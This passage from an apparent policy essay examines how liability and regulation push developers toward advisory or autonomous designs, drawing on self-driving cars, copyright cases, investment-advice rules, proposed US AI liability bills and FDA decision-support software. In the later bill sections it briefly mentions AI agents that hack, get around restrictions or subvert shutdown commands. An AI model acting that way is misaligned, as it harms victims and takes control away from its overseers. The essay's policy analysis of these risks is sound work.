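Waymo also saves the driver's wages. If a ride takes 20 minutes and a driver would cost $24 an hour, removing the driver saves $8 a ride, or about $208 million a year at half a million rides a week. That would pay for a verdict the size of the one in *Benavides* every 14 months, although Waymo has to spend some of the savings on sensors, maintenance and remote staff. A private owner who uses level 3 still has to sit in the car, so the manufacturer takes on responsibility without saving anyone's wages.

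This difference probably explains why carmakers are investing in level 4 while abandoning level 3. Mercedes is testing driverless S-Class taxis in Abu Dhabi, and TechInsights sees other manufacturers outside China making the same move through partnerships. Liability seems to have pushed manufacturers away from level 3, toward either systems that leave responsibility with a driver or driverless services that earn enough to cover the liability.

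A car without a driver can still leave some decisions to a human. Under German law, a level 4 car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself in a safe state, normally by stopping. It then proposes maneuvers to a human supervisor, who need not be in the car and decides whether to allow one. This is an advisory step inside an autonomous product, and it adds little burden because the car seldom needs it.

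Waymo's position also gives regulators a single company to hold to account. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops. Because the law treats a Tesla owner using a level 2 system as the driver, the owner needed no autonomous vehicle permit that the state could restrict to use the system on the same freeways.

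## Copyright and investment services: products rebuilt to fit a legal line

Software is much cheaper to rebuild than a car, so its makers can fit their products to a legal boundary more closely than BMW or Mercedes could. In copyright, companies have designed services around a single court ruling, even when the design wasted equipment. In investment services, regulators have long separated firms that recommend trades from firms that make them, a distinction close to the one between advisory and autonomous AI.

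### Napster's index and its replacements

Napster let people copy music files directly from one another's computers and ran a central index showing who had which song. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with the record companies that Napster was liable for its users' copying. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Supreme Court Allows Liability for Inducing Copyright Infringement* explains that Napster knew about the copying, took no steps to prevent it and used its index to help people find the files. An injunction effectively shut the service down later that year. Napster settled for about $26 million and declared bankruptcy, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*.

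The obvious fix was to remove the index. Seltzer's *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* describes how programmers and entrepreneurs quickly built decentralized programs for the same users. Grokster's and StreamCast's software let users' computers search one another, so neither company kept a list of songs or could easily stop anyone from copying one. Someone looking for a song would have noticed little difference, but in 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that neither company was liable, mainly because neither controlled the exchange of files. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, this was the first time a court had protected a file-sharing company in a music piracy case.

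This protection ended less than a year later, in June 2005, when the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* The Court held that a company is liable for inducing infringement if it distributes a product suitable for infringing, intends people to infringe with it, and they do. The justices found substantial evidence of all three and sent the case back to the trial court, which later ruled that StreamCast had induced infringement. Removing the index that made Napster liable hadn't changed the software's purpose.

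### One copy, or one antenna, per customer

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision developed a video recorder whose hard drive sat on the company's premises instead of in the customer's home. The system stored a separate copy of a program for each customer who recorded it, although a single shared copy would have been more efficient. A 2-gigabyte show recorded by 10,000 customers would take up 20 terabytes.

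The duplication had a legal purpose, because copyright owners control public performances but not private ones. In *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Cablevision. Filewrapper's *Second Circuit* (2008) explains that each transmission wasn't public because it went to one subscriber from a copy that subscriber had made. The court also compared Cablevision to a shop owner who charges customers to use a photocopier, reasoning that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy, even though Cablevision owned the machine and did the rest of the work.

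Aereo applied the same idea to live television. JD Supra's *Cheap Internet TV Thwarted* describes how it kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in warehouses. It used individual antennas for its subscribers, although one large antenna could have served a whole city. Aereo won consistently in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014. Congress had extended copyright law to cover cable systems that retransmit broadcasts, and the majority found that Aereo did much the same thing, according to internetcases' *Supreme Court says Aereo publicly performed TV broadcasts* (2014). The use of separate copies did not change the result, nor did the fact that the system did nothing until a subscriber chose a program, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Am. Broad. Cos. v. Aereo, Inc* notes.

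Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues dissented. According to the Federalist Society, Scalia wanted a bright-line test based on who had chosen to act, and he thought Aereo hadn't performed anything because subscribers picked the programs. Under his test, a clerk who clicks "approve" has made the payment and the software's developer hasn't, but a judge following the majority's approach could decide that the software was functionally an agent despite the click. The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* came closer to Scalia when they focused on whose browser had contacted Amazon's servers.

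Aereo's defeat should worry developers more than Napster's, because Aereo built its service around a published ruling. A test based on function or purpose catches redesigns that change nothing important, but it also makes compliance riskier. If an approval step costs a developer $3 per customer and saves $5 in liability when courts accept it, the step is worth adding only if the developer thinks the chance of acceptance is above 60%. Developers unsure how judges will see the product may therefore leave out a useful check, or add a very cheap one and hope it is enough.

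### The money that followed Cablevision

The Cablevision ruling may also have affected where investors put money. Lerner (2011), in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, compared investment in American cloud companies with investment in European ones, because French and German courts had taken a narrower view of such companies' rights. After the ruling, average quarterly investment rose by about 41% in the United States and 27% in the European Union, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted under Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations*. If American investment had grown at the European rate, it would have been about 10% lower after the ruling.

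The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, funded the study. Its members had an interest in showing that lighter copyright liability has economic benefits. The European figures are also very small, rising from $7.0 million a quarter to $8.9 million, so one or two deals could have changed the comparison. Investors also had other reasons to prefer American cloud companies in those years. The result is believable, since investors usually like knowing that a product is legal, but the study can't show how much of the extra growth the ruling caused.

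Even if the ruling caused the whole difference, that difference measures the value of legal protection, not the value of separate copies. Cablevision's customers gained nothing from having 10,000 identical files on its disks. A law that favored advisory AI could similarly attract investment to products with an approval step, whether or not that step led to better decisions.

### Recommending a trade and placing it

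US law requires investment advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it exempts publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. Christopher Lowe, who had a criminal record, kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC barred him from the advisory business. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exemption because they didn't give personal advice. Lowe could therefore keep recommending investments to any number of subscribers despite the bar.

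The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, later wrote a similar exemption. Two federal courts had ruled that requiring publishers to register before giving standardized trading advice violated their freedom of speech. The CFTC's *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000) describes the resulting Rule 4.14(a)(9), which exempts advisors from registration if they meet two conditions. They may not direct clients' accounts, which means having authority to make trades without the client's specific authorization. They also may not tailor advice to a client's holdings or circumstances.

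One of the CFTC's examples could describe a simple AI product. A computerized trading system produces daily instructions to buy or sell a futures contract, and the advisor sends the same instructions to every client by email, website or phone. The advisor is exempt from registering, but would have to register if it had authority to place the same trades without asking clients. The commission reasoned that such authority goes beyond speech, so requiring registration raises no free-speech problem.

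The second condition makes this a poor model for favoring advisory AI in general. An advisor who watches a client's positions and suggests trades based on them has to register, even if the client places every trade. The CFTC thought that people who receive tailored advice will very likely use it in place of their own judgment. A similar rule for AI would exempt a newsletter written by software but not a chatbot that used details of a user's savings to recommend what to do with them, though most people would call both advisory.

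Exempt advisors avoid the CFTC's recordkeeping and ethics training requirements, as well as its procedure for customer claims. The Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigned against registration, also lists fingerprinting, fees and handing over subscriber lists as burdens of registering in its *CFTC Challenge*. The CFTC described the economic burden as minimal. It was probably large enough to bother someone running a newsletter alone, but too small to make a big firm redesign a profitable product. Fraud rules still apply to exempt advisors. The exemption remains in force, and the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still lists the same two conditions.

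### Customers told not to think

The most interesting case for the decision test involved Recurrence, software that read currency prices, told users when to buy and sell, and cost up to $4,500. Users could place each trade themselves, so they nominally made the decisions. But the advertisements told them to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and said a successful customer needed a "lack of ego". The seller, AVCO, also supplied a list of brokers who would follow the signals for customers who didn't want to place the orders.

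Recurrence brought in more than $4 million in sales, but trading on its signals produced substantial losses. AVCO based its claims of huge profits on simulations and didn't disclose this in its advertisements. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit held that AVCO was a commodity trading advisor and had committed fraud. It also found part of the trial court's injunction unconstitutional because it covered distributing the software as speech.

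AVCO's marketing mattered to the fraud finding because it had urged customers to rely entirely on the signals, so the judges could treat false claims about the software as false claims about the trades. A developer that advertised an AI payment assistant by promising that clerks could approve everything without reading it would create similar evidence against itself. There would be much less evidence if the developer made no such promise and simply designed a screen that clerks clicked through.

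### Paying extra not to be asked

Some newsletter publishers began placing the trades they recommended. In a service called auto-trading, a subscriber authorized a broker to take instructions directly from the publisher and learned of each trade only afterward. In 2005 the SEC sued one provider, Terry's Tips, and described the practice as new but spreading rapidly (SEC, 2005). The SEC alleged that the company had signed up more than 1,200 auto-trading clients and had projected annual returns of 100% while portfolios following its strategies were losing heavily.

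Newsletters usually charged a fee for auto-trading on top of the subscription. This is unusually clear evidence of demand for autonomy, because subscribers paid more to have someone else act on the same recommendations. They may have valued speed, since publishers timed the instructions to market events, or they may just have disliked placing the trades themselves.

The extra service also brought the publisher under heavier regulation. The SEC's *All About Auto-Trading* (2009), a warning to investors, explains that the agency generally considers newsletter firms that offer auto-trading to be investment advisers. In 2024 a court ruled that Seeking Alpha, a stock analysis website, was a publisher, and distinguished it from auto-trading firms that communicated personally with subscribers and placed their trades, according to Mondaq (2024). A publisher can therefore sell advice to thousands of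 people without registering, while a registered firm can sell them the same advice and also place their trades.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates financial supervision in the European Union, drew the legal line at whether the client approves each trade. Its *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2012) considers a website that automatically copies the trades of a third party chosen by the client. This counts as portfolio management, so the website needs authorization, must assess whether the service suits each client and must send regular reports. If the client has to confirm each trade before it happens, the service isn't portfolio management, though it may still count as investment advice.

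ESMA also anticipated an easy way around the rule, in which the client sets only the amount to invest or the most they are prepared to lose. That client hasn't made the individual decisions, so the service is still portfolio management. But a client who specifies exactly what to buy and at what price has made the decision, even if software later places the order unattended. By the same reasoning, a monthly spending limit wouldn't make an invoice-paying agent advisory, but a clerk who told it to pay one supplier $4,200 on Friday would have made the decision. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) extends this approach to crypto-assets.

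Most European brokers that offer automatic copy trading lack a portfolio management license and outsource the service to a company that has one, according to TradeInformer's *ESMA is mad about copy trading*. They could have complied by adding a confirmation screen, but outsourcing lets them keep the product autonomous. AI developers could respond to certification in the same way if a certified company were allowed to operate their agents for them.

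### When registration is affordable

Companies that offer automated portfolio management, or robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, register as investment advisers, ask clients about their goals, and then buy and sell for them. By 2017 these services were common enough that the SEC published guidance on choosing one, suggesting that investors consider how much human contact they wanted and look up the firm's registration. The growth of robo-advisers suggests that many people will hand over routine investment decisions when a regulated firm offers to make them cheaply. It is weaker evidence of how many would have preferred advice, because low fees and small minimum balances also attracted customers who couldn't have afforded a human adviser.

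Software firms can make registration affordable by spreading its cost over many clients. If registering and complying cost a firm $200,000 a year, that would be $2,000 per client with 100 clients but only $4 with 50,000. In the earlier example, an autonomous invoice system earned its developer $20 more per customer each month than the advisory design. A $200,000 annual cost would make the advisory design more profitable only for developers with fewer than about 830 customers. Larger developers would register and keep selling the agent. A charge of $21 per customer per month would make the advisory design more profitable for developers of any size, because the total charge would grow with every sale.

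## Proposals to make autonomy costlier than advice

A developer that sells more agents faces more claims, so its liability costs grow with sales. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would use liability to raise the cost of the most powerful autonomous systems, while a bill in the US Senate would lower the cost of systems that advise professionals. Most other plans before lawmakers treat autonomous and advisory designs alike.

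### Strict liability where three properties meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He considers a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to. A strongly general system has a wide scope and can do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. A strongly intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is intelligent but narrow.

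Aguirre's regime would treat creating or operating a system with all three properties as an abnormally dangerous activity, like transporting explosives. The companies responsible would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused. Their liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole loss from any one of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. If a start-up's agent, built on another company's model, emptied a customer's bank account, the customer could collect from the model's supplier. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also halt work that clearly endangered the public.

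A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbor if its system is weak (roughly, below human experts at its intended tasks), narrow, or passive, or if the system's expected harm is negligible. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case, a documented argument that the system meets one of these conditions. Developers of small systems would only need to give credible estimates of the computing power used to train and run them.

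Only the passive safe harbor could favor advice, because a system can qualify however general or intelligent it is. A careless developer would still be liable. In the airline example, a liability gap of this kind justified the cost of an employee's check only when errors were fairly common. But Aguirre is mainly concerned with disasters, where even a tiny chance of an error can cost more in expected liability than the check does. He hopes that companies facing this much liability would not build systems that risk such disasters until they could make them controllable.

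One proposal would introduce liability first because regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. The proposal would then add licensing with five risk tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
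| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case keeping the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that limit, and requirements such as controllability and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

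A general, expert-level adviser would fall in RT-2 and the equivalent agent in RT-3, so the agent's developer would need permission before having anything to test. The wait for permission could matter more to a company in a hurry than the prospect of lawsuits years later. No legislature has enacted the regime.

### Immunity when a professional is in charge

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, would reduce the cost of advice rather than raise the cost of autonomy. A developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment when using tools.

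In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before release. A model card would describe the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. A model specification would set out the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden prompt it receives before the user types anything. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of how the product fails. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update these documents, and it would lose its immunity if missing the deadline led to harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

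The bill assumes that a professional stands between the software and the client, but it doesn't require the professional to approve the software's actions beforehand. Its definition of an error includes an "action" as well as a recommendation. The bill includes independent judgment in its definition of a professional but doesn't separately require it for each decision. If a lawyer let an agent file routine court documents overnight, the agent's developer could claim immunity by arguing that the lawyer used judgment in choosing and configuring it, though a court might disagree. Congress could steer developers toward advice more reliably by requiring the professional to approve each output before it takes effect.

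The bill also wouldn't help the airline or the invoice company, because their employees aren't licensed professionals. Where it does apply, courts already place much of the responsibility on the professional, so it would mostly make an existing reduction in developers' liability more certain. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

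### Plans that mostly ignore the distinction

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply the same rules to software that recommends and software that acts. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties, and strictly liable for products with an unreasonably dangerous defect.

The bill could greatly affect office software because its definition of harm includes financial injury, which US courts mostly leave to the contract between buyer and seller. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. If a badly designed invoice system sent $4,200 to a fraudster, its developer might therefore owe the money whether or not a clerk had approved the payment. However, the bill lists individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, as able to sue,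 so a business that lost money might need an attorney general to act.

The financial injury rule would raise the cost of both designs. It might favor advice slightly, because the bill keeps the test of whether a safer design was available, such as one with an approval step. The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to its judiciary committee in September 2025. The bill has not become law either and faces the same January deadline.

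In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. A system's degree of autonomy was one factor in deciding whether it was high-risk, along with the severity and likelihood of harm. Operators of other systems could have avoided liability by showing that they had taken proper care. Liability would have fallen on the airline more often than on its software supplier, although an airline that expected to pay for errors would offer less for the software. The European Commission never proposed strict liability of this kind. Instead, it proposed the milder AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it.

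The AI break-ins of 2026 led to a US bill specifically about agents. Hawley announced on September 29 that he would introduce legislation making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Two days later, Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

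Hawley also wants the law to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to AI companies. Hacking law requires intent, which now gives agents an advantage that his bill could remove. But the bill wouldn't penalize autonomy itself, because a developer that wasn't reckless would owe nothing extra for building an agent. At a hearing that week, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

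The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of six listed "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies two of them as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar also name subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability.

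These three traits concern what a system can do, not whether a person approves its actions, so none of them is autonomy as such. Under the bill, a model that could automate AI research would be illegal even if it submitted every design to an engineer, while an agent that paid invoices unattended could be legal if its underlying model lacked the three traits. The bill has not become law.

### When anyone can turn an adviser into an agent

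Aguirre defines passive AI as "very limited in its ability even under modest modification to take actions" or to perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control. Without the condition about modification, a developer could sell a highly capable model as an adviser, knowing that customers would soon connect it to their email and bank accounts.

However, the condition also excludes most products that a steering law should reward. Suppose an invoice adviser displays the supplier, the amount and the date for each payment it recommends. A programmer could turn this adviser into an agent, without changing the model, by writing a short script that reads the display and sends the money. Most general models good enough to recommend payments would probably fail Aguirre's test for this reason. Unless another safe harbor applied, a developer using an expert-level model would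 be strictly liable whether or not it included a clerk. The risk tiers have the same problem, because they count a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so.

Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to create a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training "myopic" models with limited planning ability, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either might count as passive but would lose much of its value as an adviser. Such an oracle, for example, would not tell a clerk which invoices to pay.

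A more practical rule would judge the product as sold and hold whoever converts it responsible for the conversion. The AI LEAD Act includes the second part. It treats a deployer (whoever uses or operates the AI) as a developer if the deployer deliberately changes the product's purpose or function in a way the original developer didn't authorize or reasonably anticipate. The original developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by that change. If Congress added a safe harbor for advisory products, the invoice adviser's developer could keep its discount, while the company that wrote the payment script would be liable for the resulting agent.

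The difficulty is deciding what a developer should have anticipated. Developers know that customers connect models to tools, so a court could decide that every conversion was foreseeable and deny the discount to everyone. A more lenient court could let developers profit from conversions that they officially discourage. Legislators could reduce the problem by making the safe harbor depend on precautions. A developer can look for automated use and cut off customers who run the model unattended if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download.

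Aguirre's safe harbor for small systems avoids these arguments because regulators can count computing operations, but it would cover more capable systems every year. Its threshold would be at most a tenth of his caps on computing. He cites a study finding that the computing needed for a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that rate applied to general models, a model using a tenth of the computing allowed by the cap could match today's full-cap performance in about two and a half years. That model would qualify for ordinary liability however autonomous it was.

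### Whether immune developers would still improve their advice

A developer shielded from lawsuits by the RISE Act would have less reason to prevent errors, but it might still have a commercial one. Suppose an AI tool reviews contracts for law firms and misses a serious problem in one contract in 200, costing the client $10,000 each time. Halving the error rate would prevent an average of $25 of harm per contract. A firm that had to compensate clients for every miss would pay up to $25 more per contract for the better tool, so an immune developer could still profit from improving it. The fall in medical instrument patents after US states capped malpractice damages supports the argument that customers' liability gives developers a reason to improve their products.

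The incentive is weaker for errors that professionals can't catch. Lawyers are generally liable only if they were careless. If a careful lawyer would miss half of the tool's errors, the firm pays only for the other half, so the better tool is worth only $12.50 more per contract to the firm. Clients bear the remaining $12.50. Under the RISE Act, they couldn't recover it from the developer unless the developer had been reckless or worse. Errors that professionals can't catch will probably become a larger share of the total as professionals use AI for analysis they can't easily repeat.

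The bill's disclosure rules would help with the first kind of error, because a firm won't pay extra for accuracy it can't see. But the bill judges a model card by industry standards and the practice of the developer's peers, so a vague card might meet that standard if the whole industry described its errors vaguely. Congress could also limit the immunity to errors a careful professional should have caught. Developers would then have reason to reduce the remaining errors or make them easier to spot.

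### Harm larger than the company

The disasters that most concern Aguirre could cost more than any developer owns. Joint and several liability helps when a start-up builds on a large company's model, but less when the largest companies cause the harm themselves. Personal liability could deter executives whose company would go bankrupt anyway, and a prison sentence doesn't depend on anyone's wealth. But both penalties would require proof of serious misconduct, which an honest but overconfident executive might not have committed. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risk from a new technology, and he sees comprehensive regulation as the eventual remedy.

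To keep liability affordable, the European Parliament proposed capping total compensation for deaths and injuries from one operation of a high-risk system at €2 million. With 100 deaths, that would have been €20,000 per death. A cap makes a risk easier to insure, but it gives operators no financial reason to prevent harm above the limit.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable disasters before they happen. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of a related failure that costs $20 million. Adding $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller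 failure would make the developer's expected punitive damages equal the expected loss from the disaster.

The biggest AI companies might survive such a judgment, since Anthropic now earns more than that in revenue each quarter. A start-up couldn't pay it, so Weil's approach would also need compulsory insurance to deter small developers.

Weil's approach avoids the problem of defining "passive". Developers of agents would pay more if their systems created more risk of disaster, and the developer of an advisory system that could help someone make a biological weapon would pay too. But courts would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. If the judge in the example put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower figure is 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that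 few punitive awards far above a single-digit ratio to compensation are constitutional. The approach also fails if the first serious failure is the disaster itself.

### Moving abroad or downloading a model

Aguirre concedes that companies can generally avoid a local ban on developing a technology by moving, as Uber did when it took its test cars to Arizona. Liability is harder to escape because it usually depends on where the harm happens. A developer that built its agent in Singapore could still face a lawsuit in California if the agent emptied a Californian's bank account. If the developer had no assets in the United States, the victim's main difficulty would be collecting damages.

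The AI LEAD Act would allow a deployer to be held liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An airline that bought a cheap agent from an unreachable foreign company would take on that company's liability, so it would have reason to demand insurance, a lower price or an approval step.

The same rule would help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an airline built its rebooking agent on a model from an anonymous group, passengers could still sue the airline. Aguirre would apply his safety criteria to all open-weight models and have regulators assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. That might persuade established developers to stop publishing capable models, but existing copies would remain available and developers elsewhere could release more. Holding deployers liable works better against companies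 that use these models, though it would have little effect on criminals or people with no assets.

Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made a related objection at the September hearing, stressing the need to keep up with China in AI, Roll Call reports. This is a weak argument against liability for products sold in the US, because Chinese sellers could face the same rules as American ones. An American airline that used a Chinese agent would face the same potential claims from passengers as if it used an American one.

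The objection is stronger against Aguirre's broader goal of stopping companies from building the most powerful autonomous systems at all. American liability law would give a Chinese company that sold nothing in the US little reason to stop, and the US could lose whatever military or scientific advantage those systems offered. Aguirre proposes an agreement between the US and China, enforced through the few companies that make advanced AI chips. A liability rule for invoice software or travel booking can affect what American customers buy without such an agreement.

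## Medical software: an exemption for recommendations that a clinician can check

Since 2016, US law has excluded some advisory medical software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software can qualify if it gives a clinician recommendations along with enough information to check them, but autonomous software can't. The developer can then sell the qualifying software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is probably the clearest existing case of a law that makes advisory software cheaper to sell than autonomous software.

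### Four conditions

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four of the section's conditions to qualify, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

The first condition excludes software intended to analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace, even if a doctor carefully checks the result. To qualify for the exemption, software therefore has to work from findings that someone else has already produced. It can use a radiologist's report but not the scan, and a single blood glucose result but not the stream of readings from a continuous monitor.

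Under the second condition, the software must display, analyze or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines. FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance. This expectation favors established measures over new ones.

The third condition is that the software supports a health professional or gives them recommendations. Software that issues a specific directive does not meet this condition, nor does software that advises patients, even if its advice is cautious.

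The fourth condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data, methods and validation in plain language, and that the software point out any missing information about the patient. This condition separates two programs in FDA's examples, both of which rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. The program for depression does neither, so it is a device.

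This condition is hard to meet for AI that gives good advice but can't explain it. In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is a device partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced its suggestions.

However, the conditions don't require evidence that doctors read the explanations. FDA notes only that some developers may need to test usability. A developer keeps its exemption even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the explanations, so the law does better on the design test than on the decision test.

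### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt. Developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

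Law firms disagree about what this means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* reads it as allowing such software to count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read it to mean that the software still fails the third condition but FDA is choosing not to act. FDA's wording supports the second reading. The difference matters to a developer planning years ahead, because FDA can start enforcing the condition without asking Congress.

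The change also makes the doctor's role slightly more passive, because a doctor has to choose from a list but can simply agree with a single recommendation. However, a list gives the doctor little choice if it is padded with poor options.

The guidance contains many pairs of similar products that fall on opposite sides of the line.

| Task | FDA doesn't enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
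|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart trouble | Estimates future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Choosing an antibiotic | Recommends one from symptoms and history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Writing a radiology report | Summarizes the radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Analyzes the image itself |
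| Treating back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Does the same for acute pain after an injury |

The first and last rows reflect FDA's view that a clinician in a hurry can't properly review a recommendation and so is more prone to automation bias. Cooley objects that FDA cites only one aeronautics article from 2004 to support this concern, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Gary Weissman, a critical care doctor and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions* that nobody has clearly defined a time-critical emergency or what it takes to understand the basis for a recommendation. Covington adds that FDA still hasn't explained where urgency begins.

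FDA's concern is plausible even if FDA offers little evidence for it. But the rule removes the reward for advisory design in emergencies, where mistakes can be most serious. A developer of stroke software, for example, needs FDA's permission whether or not its product advises the doctor.

### What the exemption is worth

FDA's fees are the smallest part of what an exempt developer saves. In the year to September 2026, FDA charged $26,067 to review a 510(k), the usual application for a device similar to one already on sale, and $173,782 to review a De Novo request, which is for new kinds of device. A device developer also has to pay for testing and a quality system, wait for the decision, and sometimes apply again when it updates the product.

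Estimates of the full cost vary widely. A 2010 survey led by the inventor and investor Josh Makower put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at $31 million, including $24 million for work related to FDA requirements. But the survey mostly covered physical devices, and software should usually cost much less. The companies that answered also had an interest in lighter regulation.

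Suppose a developer can sell an exempt product now, or spend $500,000 on testing and wait nine months to sell a more capable one that earns $100,000 a month. If the exempt product earns $80,000 a month, the more capable one takes almost six years to catch up in total earnings after testing costs. If the exempt product earns only $30,000 a month, the more capable one catches up in 20 months. The exemption is therefore a strong incentive when a checkable product is worth nearly as much to hospitals as a more capable one, but weak when most of the value comes from reading scans or acting alone.

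### How developers responded

The products that developers kept within the exemption are hard to count, because exempt software doesn't have to appear in any FDA register. The agency's list of authorized AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, about three quarters of them in radiology, where the first condition makes exemption impossible. Radiology's large share could mean that makers of text-based tools are staying exempt, but it could also mean that image analysis is the most successful kind of medical AI.

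The conditions do seem to have shaped some products. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, limits full use to verified health professionals and cites journal articles for its answers. These features match the third and fourth conditions, though doctors would probably want citations anyway.

Other developers sold software that seems to fall outside the exemption. Without FDA clearance, the medical records company Epic Systems sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. FDA has listed sepsis alerts as devices since its 2022 guidance. Developers have little reason to stay within an exemption's limits if they think they can sell a non-exempt product without clearance.

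### Flagging a scan without diagnosing it

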